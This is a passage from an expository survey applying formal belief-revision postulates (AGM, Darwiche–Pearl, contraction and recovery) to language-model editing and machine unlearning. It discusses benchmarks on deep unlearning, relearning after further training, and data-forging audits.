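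Trying to preserve only true beliefs instead would force us to take sides on everything. While we thought the car was there, we were committed to both "The car is there or it is raining in Oslo" and "The car is there or it is not raining in Oslo." If the car is gone, the weather makes only one of these true. To keep that belief after learning that the car is gone, we'd have to form an opinion about the weather in Oslo.

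*Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle* (Schulte, 2001) derives a precise notion of minimal change from Pareto optimality. Exactly three postulates characterize the revisions that are minimal in this sense. Together they are weaker than the AGM postulates, so AGM requires more than minimal change in this sense.

Rott takes no position on whether people should change their beliefs as little as possible, and accepts that AGM can be read as requiring minimal change when new information is consistent with the old beliefs. But a correction always contradicts an old belief, and in that case the AGM postulates don't require any particular old belief to be kept. Citing AGM therefore can't justify a distance measure for model editing.

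### Do language models have beliefs to revise?

Hase and colleagues question whether belief revision applies to language models. A model trained on text by many authors may simulate those authors without holding views itself, in which case a bare edit request doesn't specify whose belief should change. That could explain why an edit works in one context and fails in another. The model may also be more like a database, whose contradictions are the fault of the people who built it. Even if the model has beliefs, training on a fixed set of texts gave it little pressure to learn how to revise them. It is not obvious why a few steps of fine-tuning on a sentence about Beyoncé's latest album would make it revise its beliefs rationally. The evidence is mixed, though, since models sometimes rely more on sources that have proved informative during fine-tuning.

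Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that whether a model has beliefs depends on what its internal states are for. A state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. Carrying information isn't enough, since tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife and the snow doesn't believe anything. Imagining that we are the chef of a French restaurant isn't a belief either, because nothing has gone wrong if we aren't. In a model trained only to predict text, a state works as intended if it improves the predictions, even when it represents the world wrongly. On this view such models generally have no beliefs, but models fine-tuned for truthfulness may.

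They also propose measuring how strongly a model believes a claim by asking it whether the claim is true, then dividing the total probability of answers that agree by the total probability of answers that agree or disagree. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.2 and evasive answers 0.2, its degree of belief is 0.75.

Hofweber and colleagues hold that rules for rational revision don't apply to an edit, because it is made to the model from outside. Rules of coherence do apply to the result if the model aims at truth. For example, if an edited model has degree of belief 0.6 in a claim and also 0.6 in its negation, its squared errors add up to $0.4^2+0.6^2=0.52$ whichever is true. With 0.5 for each, the total would always be 0.50, so the model could be more accurate whatever the facts are. Even then, it is hard to say what is to blame for the incoherence, because the model also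 learned to imitate contradictory text.

An editor can still use postulates by stating them for inputs and outputs alone. P1 to P4 involve only labels. Delgrande and colleagues show that AGM-style revision needs little more than a set of sentences, a set of possible worlds and a rule for which sentences are true in which worlds. *AGM-Bench* tests whether the conclusions that language models reach as new information arrives satisfy success, vacuity, extensionality and three other AGM postulates.

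The doubts about belief still affect how an editor should write the tests. If a model simulates different speakers in different contexts, giving the new answer to a bare question proves little, and the editor has to specify the contexts in which that answer should appear. The postulates also need a new justification, because the model may not be a rational believer. Vacuity is still worth requiring because every unnecessary change risks damage. Extensionality keeps the result from depending on how training happened to store a function. Success is the hardest to justify as a universal requirement, because it suits only requests from trusted sources.

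## Postulates for an edit that removes

A removal request specifies what to remove but not a replacement, so the revision postulates don't fit it. Logicians have a separate list of postulates for contraction, which is removing a belief without adding another. Most of them suit unlearning, but recovery does not. It requires that adding a removed belief back also restore everything that was removed with it, whereas someone who asks a developer to delete private data wants the rest to stay deleted even if the model relearns one piece.

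### The contraction postulates

Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024), in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, list the eight AGM postulates for removing a sentence $p$ from a belief set $K$.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K\div p=Cn(K\div p)$ | The result contains everything that follows from it |
| Inclusion | $K\div p\subseteq K$ | Contraction adds no beliefs |
| Vacuity | If $p\notin K$, then $K\div p=K$ | If we didn't believe $p$, nothing changes |
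| Success | If $p$ is not a tautology, then $p\notin K\div p$ | We no longer believe $p$ |
| Recovery | $K\subseteq(K\div p)+p$ | Adding $p$ back restores every original belief |
| Extensionality | If $p\equiv q$, then $K\div p=K\div q$ | Wording makes no difference |
| Conjunctive overlap | $(K\div p)\cap(K\div q)\subseteq K\div(p\wedge q)$ | A belief that survives the removal of $p$ and the removal of $q$ also survives the removal of "$p$ and $q$" |
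| Conjunctive inclusion | If $p\notin K\div(p\wedge q)$, then $K\div(p\wedge q)\subseteq K\div p$ | If giving up "$p$ and $q$" costs us $p$, it costs us everything that giving up $p$ would |

The recovery postulate is meant to prevent needless losses. The other seven postulates permit an operator that discards everything except tautologies whenever we ask it to remove a belief.

Possible worlds show why AGM contraction satisfies recovery. If we believe $p$, it is true in every world our beliefs allow. Contraction adds some worlds in which $p$ is false, and adding $p$ back removes exactly those worlds.

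Contraction by $p$ keeps the conditional "if $p$, then $q$" for every old belief $q$, so $q$ follows again if $p$ is added back. AGM builds contractions from remainders, the maximal subsets of $K$ that don't imply $p$, and every remainder contains this conditional. Suppose one didn't. Since the remainder is maximal, adding the conditional would make it imply $p$, so the remainder itself must imply $(p\to q)\to p$. In classical logic that formula is equivalent to $p$, which no remainder implies.

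*Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures* (2024) defines the information in a belief as minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, and contracts by adding the most probable worlds in which $p$ is false. If our beliefs allow worlds with a total probability of 0.20 and the most probable world in which $p$ is false has probability 0.05, adding that world loses $\log_2(0.25/0.20)\approx0.32$ bits. This operator also satisfies the AGM postulates, including recovery, whatever the probabilities are.

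### Cleopatra's children

The recovery postulate fits some cases well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then believes it again, seems to regain all her original beliefs.

Sven Ove Hansson's best-known counterexample to Recovery concerns Cleopatra. We read in a book that she had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend tells us that the book is a novel, so we stop believing that she had a child. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Recovery then requires us to believe in both the son and the daughter again, although only the novel mentioned them. This happens because AGM contraction keeps conditionals such as "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" after we have rejected their only source.

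Recovery can restore beliefs even when the removed belief returns only as a consequence of a new one. Suppose we believe that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal, and then give up the belief that he is a criminal. If we later learn that he is a shoplifter, it follows that he is a criminal, and recovery requires us to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

Hansson looked for a weaker guard against needless losses. Core-retainment lets a contraction drop $q$ only if $q$ helps to imply $p$. More precisely, if $q$ is in $K$ but not in $K\div p$, there must be a set $K'$ with

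$$K'\subseteq K,\qquad p\notin Cn(K'),\qquad p\in Cn(K'\cup\{q\}).$$

Relevance adds the condition $K\div p\subseteq K'$, so that $q$ must help to imply $p$ in combination with everything the contraction keeps.

If beliefs form a closed set, both replacements for recovery still imply it. By the argument about remainders, the conditional "if $p$, then $q$" never helps to imply $p$, so core-retainment forbids dropping it, and recovery follows. *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) reports that in classical logic, given the other standard postulates, relevance is equivalent to vacuity and recovery together. Some logicians call this persistence the pertinacity of recovery.

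Belief bases avoid this problem. A base that contains only "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter" lacks the conditional that causes it. Removing "Cleopatra had a child" removes both sentences, since each implies it, and adding "Cleopatra had a child" again restores neither. The relevance postulate still holds, so the removal keeps unrelated beliefs. Bases are the better guide for model editing because they distinguish what someone put into the model from what merely follows from it.

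Recovery still has defenders. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* argues that anyone who takes minimal change seriously needs some postulate like it, even if the original is too permissive. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) finds recovery natural when contraction means supposing a belief might be false, but questionable when the person actually gives the belief up. A deletion is an actual change, so those doubts apply to it.

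### Severe withdrawal

Severe withdrawal, which Hans Rott proposed in 1991, is the best-studied operator on belief sets that does not satisfy recovery. Like some versions of AGM contraction, it ranks beliefs by entrenchment, where $p<q$ means we would rather give up $p$ than $q$. AGM contraction by $p$ keeps an old belief $q$ if $p<(p\vee q)$, whereas severe withdrawal keeps it only if $p<q$. Severe withdrawal therefore drops the conditional about Cleopatra's son unless we held that conditional more firmly than the belief that she had a child.

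The drawback is a property called expulsiveness. For any two beliefs that aren't tautologies, at least one of them can't be removed without also removing the other. If the scholar from the earlier example is surer that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* than that her car is in front of the house, giving up the belief about Shakespeare means also giving up the belief about the car. If she is equally sure of both, giving up either means giving up both. In unlearning, this would mean that deleting one well-established fact deletes every less firmly established fact, whatever its subject.

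According to *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2016), Lindström and Rabinowicz treated AGM contraction and severe withdrawal as two bounds, recommending neither, and placed every reasonable contraction somewhere between them.

### Cutting every route to a conclusion

Hansson's kernel contraction works directly on a belief base. A $q$-kernel is a minimal set of sentences in the base that implies $q$. An incision function selects at least one sentence from every $q$-kernel, and the contraction removes the selected sentences.

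Suppose Ann wants a system to stop revealing that she lives in Leeds ($q$). Its base doesn't contain that sentence, but it does contain

$$\{p,\ p\to q,\ r,\ r\to q\},$$

where $p$ is "Ann works at the Leeds hospital" and $r$ is "Ann's son goes to school in Leeds." The $q$-kernels are $\{p,\ p\to q\}$ and $\{r,\ r\to q\}$. Taking one sentence from each gives four minimal ways to remove $q$.

| Remove | Keep |
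|---|---|
| $p$ and $r$ | $p\to q$ and $r\to q$ |
| $p$ and $r\to q$ | $p\to q$ and $r$ |
| $p\to q$ and $r$ | $p$ and $r\to q$ |
| $p\to q$ and $r\to q$ | $p$ and $r$ |

There is no logical reason to prefer any of them. Someone editing a language model would probably remove $p$ and $r$ and keep the conditionals, because the conditionals are instances of a general pattern the model needs for other questions, namely that people tend to live near their work and their children's schools.

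After a minimal removal, relearning any one removed sentence restores $q$. For example, if the system learns again where Ann works, it can deduce where she lives. This holds for all four options, because a sentence whose return didn't restore $q$ would not have needed removing. If the editor removes all four sentences, two of them have to return before $q$ follows. An editor who expects some relearning therefore has a reason to remove more than the minimum.

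### Deep unlearning

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar standard to language models. In one example, the target fact is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still gives Xavier Ross as both Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, anyone can work out the target. Unlearning is deep if the target doesn't follow from the remaining facts under a stated set of rules. A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal achieves this, while removing only some of them does not.

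The main measure is recall. If $U$ is the set of facts that a method removed, then

$$\text{recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|},$$

where $U^*$ ranges over the minimal deep unlearning sets. Removing only $p$ in Ann's case gives a recall of 0.5, since it is half of $\{p,r\}$. Accuracy is the share of facts outside the best-matching $U^*$ that the model still gets right.

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules about families. They fine-tuned four models on these facts, then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time, using four methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the target. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the target's probability while limiting how far the model drifts. The task-vector method trains a copy heavily on the target and subtracts the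 resulting change in weights from the original model. Who's Harry Potter makes a similar subtraction from the output probabilities. The table shows average accuracy on the other facts once recall reached 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
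| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method kept 80 percent of the other facts, even though each run removed a single relationship. Gradient ascent could make a model stop giving the target fact with little other damage. It is harder to also remove the facts from which the target can be deduced, because this can mean removing more than ten of them. Most of the damage was again to facts close to the target. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts but fell to about 0.6 for family relationships.

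A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient threshold, because the target still follows from the remaining facts whenever recall is below 1. It stops following only when the removed facts include a complete minimal set, which makes recall 1. Wu and colleagues sampled minimal sets because finding the best match is computationally hard, so some of their recall figures may be too low. On the other hand, a few of the rules are stricter than real life. For example, Wyatt could be Xavier's child from an earlier marriage, in which case Camila would not be his mother.

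Later work looks for the routes in the model itself. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) extracts related facts that a model still holds and tests whether a second language model can infer the target from them. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) searches for a set of facts whose removal breaks every verified route, choosing the set with the lowest total weight. If every fact has a positive weight, this set is also minimal, so relearning any one of the removed facts reopens a route.

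### Return after further training

Recovery suits a correction that may need reversing. Suppose a developer withdraws a claim while someone checks its source. If the source proves reliable, restoring the claim should restore everything that depended on it. Saving the difference in weights guarantees this.

A removal for privacy or safety needs a different postulate. Let $F$ be the removed material and $A$ a small part of it that the model later sees again. On the rest of $F$, the edited model should do no better than the retrained reference model does after the same training:

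$$\text{score}_{F\setminus A}(\theta'\text{ after }A)\ \le\ \text{score}_{F\setminus A}(\theta_{-f}\text{ after }A).$$

The comparison is needed because some improvement is legitimate. Even a model that never saw any Korean will learn a little from a few Korean pages and then do better on others.

Many unlearning methods fail this kind of test, some even after training on material unrelated to the removed facts. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, removed answers to 100 questions on five historical topics, such as the Krakatoa eruption of 1883, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They counted an answer as forgotten only if the model failed on every rewording of the question. Before unlearning, the model answered 76 percent correctly. They then trained the unlearned models further on either unrelated data or questions about the same topics whose answers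 the models were meant to keep.

| Unlearning method | Correct after unlearning | After unrelated training | After training on the questions to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL-Div | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, trained twice as long | 1% | 3% | 3% |

GradDiff raises the loss on the removed material and lowers it on the rest. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the removed material in a random direction. KL-Div and JensUn both train the model to give a fixed refusal, but JensUn uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, unlike KL, is symmetric and bounded. With JensUn, removed facts need not return when the model relearns some of them. Even after relearning two of the five topics, the model answered at most 15 percent of the questions on the other three. The facts came from the model's original training,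 so there is no model retrained without them to serve as a reference for how much return would be normal.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, did have a retrained reference model, because their benchmark covers fictitious authors that the models learned about through fine-tuning. They scored how much of the forgotten material a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model revealed before and after further training on a mixture of forgotten and retained examples. The score rose from 0.064 to 0.071 for the reference model, from 0.126 to 0.331 for NPO, from 0.086 to 0.401 for gradient ascent, and from 0.105 to 0.742 for RMU. RMU did worst here but did well in Singh and colleagues' tests, so results on one benchmark are weak evidence about results on another.

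The topic of later training data does not reliably predict whether it will undo a removal. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes rapid recovery of forgotten information after minimal fine-tuning, even on unrelated data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on sentences of the same form about other people or things could bring back forgotten answers even when training on differently worded text about the original people or things did not. A developer who screens later training data only by subject could therefore undo a removal by accident.

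A model that regains nothing may also have passed for a bad reason. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions, and a variant regained 30. Some other models regained little because unlearning had ruined their general behavior, and others because it had barely changed them. *UNO* (2025) used a retrained model as a control in its image-generation experiments. Every unlearned model regained less than the control on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. Regaining less than the control is safer, but it still shows that the edited model differs from one that never saw the data. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) rewards that difference by scoring methods on how long the forgotten data takes to relearn.

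### The retrained reference model as the standard

When the standard is the retrained reference model, the best edit can lie a long way from the original model.

Suppose a model asked for Ann's ten-digit phone number gives the right number with probability 0.99 and refuses with probability 0.01. A reference model that never saw the number might give it with probability one in ten billion and otherwise refuse. The forward KL divergence from the original to the reference model is about 22.7 nats. Suppose the request requires only that the number not be the most probable answer. Lowering the number's probability to 0.49 and raising the refusal's to 0.51 meets the request at a divergence of only 0.66 nats. Minimizing output divergence from the original favors this edit, although anyone who samples a few answers will probably see the number. Capping the number's probability at 0.001 raises the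 divergence to 6.8 nats, and the number is still ten million times as probable as in the reference model.

Moving the weights a long way doesn't ensure removal either. Siddiqui and colleagues had suggested that models further from the original in weight space regain less of the forgotten material. Across 30 unlearned models, Chen and colleagues found only a weak relation, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance and regained material. The correlation was −0.78 for their own measure, which is based on whether the update falls on weights that matter more for the forgotten data than for the retained data. They reason that the gradient for a weight includes the activity of its input, so later training on retained data can hardly change weights whose inputs are active only on forgotten material, and edits to those weights survive. The method they built on this idea regained less than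 competing methods but lowered general performance.

The reference model need not satisfy the contraction postulates. Success can fail because, after the record that names Wyatt as Camila's child is deleted, the retrained model can still infer the relationship from the records about Xavier. Inclusion can fail if the deleted record was the only one correcting a widespread error, because the retrained model will then output the error when the original did not. Removing a record's influence is therefore a different edit from making a fact unobtainable, which is the goal of deep unlearning.

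### Equal outputs, different remains

A postulate could require the edited model to have a low divergence from the reference model, instead of from the original, on both the forgotten material and everything else. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is enough under ideal conditions. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a reference model on the English text alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to reproduce the reference model's output probabilities on both languages, until the KL divergence was close to zero.

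Judging by its outputs, the formerly bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when Lee and colleagues trained it and the reference model on Korean, it learned the language much faster. They also trained a new network with random initial weights on the same outputs, and it learned Korean at about the same rate as the reference model. An experiment with multiplication and division as the forgotten skills gave the same pattern. The outputs of the two trained copies were nearly identical, so the difference must lie in what the old weights still contained. Output divergence can't detect this difference, and an editor who minimizes that divergence starting from the original weights has no incentive to remove what remains.

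Starting from random weights costs a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise. They first suppressed the unwanted skill, then shrank the weights and mixed in random noise, and finally trained the damaged model to reproduce the outputs of the suppressed one. The perturbed weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It succeeds by doing what a limit on parameter distance would forbid.

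### The same weights with and without a record

Some researchers have defined unlearning as closeness to the reference model's weights. *Unrolling SGD* (2021) describes the usual test, which is to retrain a model without the data and measure the straight-line distance between its weights and those of the unlearned model. But the paper notes that anyone who has the retrained model could simply use it instead of the unlearned one.

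Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, raise a deeper objection. Training moves the weights according to the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. Take a model with one weight $w$ that each step moves toward the batch average $\bar x$:

$$w'=w-\eta\,(w-\bar x).$$

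The batches $\{2,4\}$ and $\{1,5\}$ both average 3, so they produce the same $w'$. If someone asks the developer to delete the record 4, the developer can point out that training on $\{1,5\}$ would have given the same model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and show that it is possible for standard models and datasets, to within a small error at each step.

If a training run without the record can reach the original weights, the original model is at distance zero from a properly retrained one. Under a definition based on closeness, the developer has then unlearned the record by doing nothing, and the same weights count as having both learned and unlearned it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced a model, and that a claim of unlearning needs an outside audit of that procedure.

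Exact unlearning, which *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) writes as $\mathcal L(\Theta_u)=\mathcal L(\Theta_r)$, withstands the objection better because it compares the distributions of the unlearned and retrained weights. Two different distributions can produce the same weights, just as a fair coin and a biased coin can both land heads. Thudi and colleagues reply that a developer could choose the batches so that even the distributions match. A definition can exclude this by fixing in advance how retraining samples its data. Formal bounds of the kind available for logistic regression also withstand the objection, since they concern the algorithm, but someone still has to verify that the developer ran it.

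How easily a developer could deceive an auditor is a separate question. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forgeries leave errors that a verifier can detect by recomputing the training steps. It also cites a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing methods can't forge a step exactly. According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), a randomly drawn example will almost never imitate another, so a forger has to construct one deliberately. These results help an auditor who has the full training log, but the objection still stands when the auditor has only the final weights, because there are no steps to recompute.

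## Postulates for a series of edits

A deployed model usually receives more than one edit, and each later edit starts from an already edited model. The AGM postulates barely limit how one revision affects the next. P4 doesn't limit this either, because it compares a request with a larger request, not a later one. Logicians have proposed further postulates for repeated revision, but these conflict with the requirement that an edit leave unrelated beliefs unchanged.

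### The same beliefs with different rankings

A committee has chosen a new director but hasn't announced the name. We believe it is Ann. If it isn't Ann, we expect Ben, then Cara, then Dan. We can write this as a ranking of four possible worlds, where lower numbers are more plausible: Ann 0, Ben 1, Cara 2, Dan 3. We believe only that the world at rank 0 is the actual one. The other ranks are dispositions that determine what we would believe after a revision.

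Suppose we learn that it isn't Ann. AGM requires us to believe it is Ben, the most plausible candidate left, but it doesn't restrict the rest of the new ranking, which could be Ben 0, Ann 1, Dan 1, Cara 2. If we then learn that it is Cara or Dan, we will believe it is Dan. Before the first message we would have picked Cara over Dan, and nothing we learned favors Dan over Cara. *Darwiche & Pearl (1997)*, a code formalization of the paper it is named after, uses these numbers for a revision that satisfies AGM but breaks the first of four further conditions.

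*On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Darwiche and Pearl, 1997) proposed those conditions because the AGM postulates permit improper responses to a sequence of observations. In the table, $K$ is our beliefs together with their ranking, $p$ is the first message and $q$ is the second. The equations compare only the beliefs, not their ranking.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words | Effect of $p$ on the ranking |
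|---|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If $q\models p$, then $(K*p)*q=K*q$ | A more specific second message makes the first redundant | Worlds where $p$ is true keep their order |
| DP2 | If $q\models\neg p$, then $(K*p)*q=K*q$ | If the second message contradicts the first, the first leaves no trace | Worlds where $p$ is false keep their order |
| DP3 | If $K*q\models p$, then $(K*p)*q\models p$ | If $q$ alone would make us believe $p$, learning $p$ first doesn't prevent it | A $p$-world ahead of a $\neg p$-world stays ahead |
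| DP4 | If $K*q\not\models\neg p$, then $(K*p)*q\not\models\neg p$ | Learning $p$ first can't make $q$ refute it | A $p$-world at least level with a $\neg p$-world doesn't fall behind it |

DP1 rules out the swap of Cara and Dan. Under the postulates together, a revision by $p$ can move the $p$-worlds forward as a group, but it cannot change the order among the $p$-worlds or among the non-$p$-worlds.

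Extensionality also needs strengthening. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2011) shows that revising by $p$ and by $\neg\neg p$ can produce the same beliefs with different rankings, even if the operator satisfies all four postulates. If we then learn $\neg p$, we may come to believe $q$ in one case and $\neg q$ in the other. Similarly, two wordings of the same edit request could produce models that answer every question alike but differ after the next edit. Booth and Meyer's stronger version of extensionality requires the beliefs to agree after a second revision as well.

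### The smallest change to the ranking

Craig Boutilier's natural revision moves the most plausible $p$-worlds to the front and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. No other operator that satisfies AGM changes the ranking less. Abhaya Nayak's lexicographic revision puts every $p$-world ahead of every $\neg p$-world and keeps the order within each group. It changes the ranking as much as the Darwiche–Pearl postulates allow.

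Booth, Chopra and Meyer retell Darwiche and Pearl's counterexample to natural revision in *Restrained Revision*. We see a strange animal that looks like a bird. As it comes closer, we see that it is red. An expert then examines it and concludes that it isn't a bird, but we should still believe that it is red. The table shows the ranking before we see the color and after revision by "red" under three operators.

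| World | Before | Natural | Lexicographic | Restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bird | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird of another color | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Red, not a bird | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither red nor a bird | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The expert's report leaves only the last two rows. Under natural revision they are tied, so we no longer have an opinion about the color, even though the report didn't concern color. Natural revision had moved only the red bird, so ruling out birds also removed the preference for red. In general, whenever a second message contradicts the beliefs that the first one produced, natural revision gives the result we would have reached without the first message.

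An edit that makes a new answer only slightly more probable than the old one has a similar weakness. It satisfies a request about the most probable answer with little output divergence, but a later edit can reverse it by shifting the probabilities slightly.

Lexicographic revision fails in a different case. We see from a distance that a creature is red, but we can't tell whether it is a bird. A bystander tells us that since it is red, it must be a bird. The creature then comes closer, and we see that it isn't one. Under lexicographic revision, we give up our own observation and conclude that the creature isn't red, because the method ranks every world that fits the bystander's rule ahead of every world that breaks it.

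Restrained revision, which Booth and colleagues introduced, makes the same change as natural revision and also breaks every remaining tie in favor of $p$. It handles both animals correctly. But suppose we believe that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, and then get persuasive evidence first against John and later against Mary. Under restrained revision, we conclude that only Mary did it. Darwiche and Pearl think we should conclude that both did, as we would under lexicographic revision. The right answer depends on whether we had better grounds for "exactly one" than for the later evidence, and the ranking doesn't record that. *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) similarly argues that another purported counterexample to a postulate of iterated revision comes from applying the theory in too little detail. For an editor, this is another reason to state the source of each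 request.

Booth and Meyer point out that breaking ties in favor of $p$ can change the ranking even if we already believed $p$. This matters for vacuity because skipping an edit when the model already gives the requested answer avoids needless damage but leaves that answer no better protected against later edits. The editor can skip it and still add the answer to the list that later edits must preserve.

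The instruction to change as little as possible is ambiguous even when applied to a formal ranking. Booth and Meyer write, "What is not always clear is what ought to be minimised."

### The conflict between relevance and repeated revision

Suppose we believe that the car is outside and the shop is open. We learn that the car is gone and the shop is open, and later that the shop is closed. Parikh's relevance axiom protects beliefs that share no vocabulary with the new information, so it requires us to keep believing that the car is gone.

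DP2 requires the opposite. "The shop is closed" contradicts the earlier message, so we must end up with the beliefs we would have if we had never received that message. If we had learned only that the shop was closed, we would have kept our original belief that the car is outside, because of the relevance axiom. DP2 and the axiom therefore require us to believe again that the car is outside, although nobody reported that it had been moved back.

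In 2008, Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki proved in *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision* that, given the AGM postulates, Parikh's axiom is inconsistent with each of the four Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Their proof used a language with three variables. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams extended the result to any belief set that divides into unrelated parts, in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*. Whatever the ranking, some message causes a conflict with DP2. For each of the other three postulates, at least one combination of ranking and message causes a conflict. As a result, Dalal's operator, which counts how many facts differ between worlds, violates the Darwiche–Pearl postulates.

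Parikh's axiom gives the better answer about the car in that story, but not in every case. Suppose the first message is instead that the car is gone or the shop is closed. We find it more plausible that the car is gone, so we believe that and still believe that the shop is open. Then we learn that the shop is closed. DP1 restores the belief that the car is outside, whereas Parikh's axiom would make us keep believing that it is gone. Restoring the belief is sensible, because we gave it up only as a guess about which half of the message was true.

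Just before the last message, our beliefs are the same in both stories, although we had evidence about the car in one and were guessing in the other. A log of past requests records that difference, but a belief set doesn't.

The editor can also avoid the DP2 conflict in the first story by sending "the car is gone" and "the shop is open" as separate requests. "The shop is closed" then contradicts only the second request, and lexicographic revision ends with the car gone and the shop closed. More generally, suppose our beliefs settle every basic fact, each request concerns one such fact, and the ranking treats a world as less plausible than any other world that departs from our beliefs on only some of the same facts. Each lexicographic revision preserves this property of the ranking, so the method satisfies both the Darwiche–Pearl postulates and the relevance condition that Peppas and colleagues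 use in their proof. It fails to satisfy both only when a request combines several facts or leaves a choice between them.

### Training as repeated revision

Two recent papers connect these postulates to machine learning. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, studies networks whose inputs and output are binary. At each training step, the inputs that the network labels 1 correspond to the worlds that a belief set allows. Aravanis proves that, under one condition, a single lexicographic revision operator and a single contraction operator can reproduce all of training, with each step as a revision followed by a contraction. The revision operator satisfies Darwiche–Pearl postulates, and the contraction operator satisfies versions adapted to contraction.

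The condition amounts to requiring that no input's label change more than once during training. It held for a network learning whether at least two of three bits are on. The network began by labeling all eight possible inputs 1 and corrected them in stages, with accuracies of 50, 62.5, 75 and 100 percent. Aravanis reports that the condition also held for a network learning to tell handwritten zeros from ones, which reached 96.67 percent accuracy on its 30 training images. Each image has 100 black-or-white pixels, so there are about $10^{30}$ possible inputs, too many to check the condition on all of them.

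In the proof, the sentences for each step are chosen by looking at how the network's labels changed, so the proof describes training but does not predict it. The proof also does not cover a series in which a later edit undoes an earlier one, because a label then changes twice.

Aravanis also cites results on whether a revision method eventually reaches the truth. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets showed that lexicographic revision can be a universal learning method under suitable assumptions, meaning that it solves every problem that any method can solve. Minimal revision, their term for Boutilier's operator, isn't universal in general, although Baccini and colleagues (2025) identified some finite settings in which it is. Over a long series of revisions, the operator that changes least at each step can therefore fail to reach the truth where lexicographic revision succeeds.

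Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, in *Iterated Belief Change as Learning*, use repeated belief change to train a classifier. They drop the success postulate so that the classifier can tolerate noisy examples. Their operator shifts the ranking one step at a time, so if the most plausible world in which a sentence is true starts at rank 3, we have to hear the sentence four times before we believe it. A positive example also makes similar inputs more acceptable, though less so the further they are from it.

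The classifier provably doesn't depend on the order of the examples, because it scores an input with a sum. It counts the features in which the input differs from each positive example and from the exact opposite of each negative one, adds up these counts, and subtracts a constant. Across 58 datasets, it performed about as well as Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, and had slightly better recall than the other methods tested, but it was less accurate than more advanced models such as neural networks. It also has to keep every training example. A single correction may have no visible effect, so the classifier is unsuitable when an editor needs a trusted request to work the first time.

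### How small edits add up

Language models lose earlier edits during a long series, as Yang, Sun and colleagues found after 1,000 edits. They also lose answers to unrelated questions, as the KLOD experiments showed after 3,000. How a procedure combines its edits matters more for these failures than the number of edits. In tests by Liu, Liu and colleagues, MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down after about 2,000 edits made one after another, while 10,000 edits computed jointly still worked.

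How far the weights drift over a series of edits depends on the directions of the edits. Suppose each of 3,000 edits moves a weight matrix by 0.1 percent of its original norm. The total change is $\sqrt{3000}\times0.1\approx5.5$ percent if the edits are all at right angles to each other, and 300 percent if they all point the same way. An approximation error that recurs in every edit accumulates as if the edits all pointed the same way.

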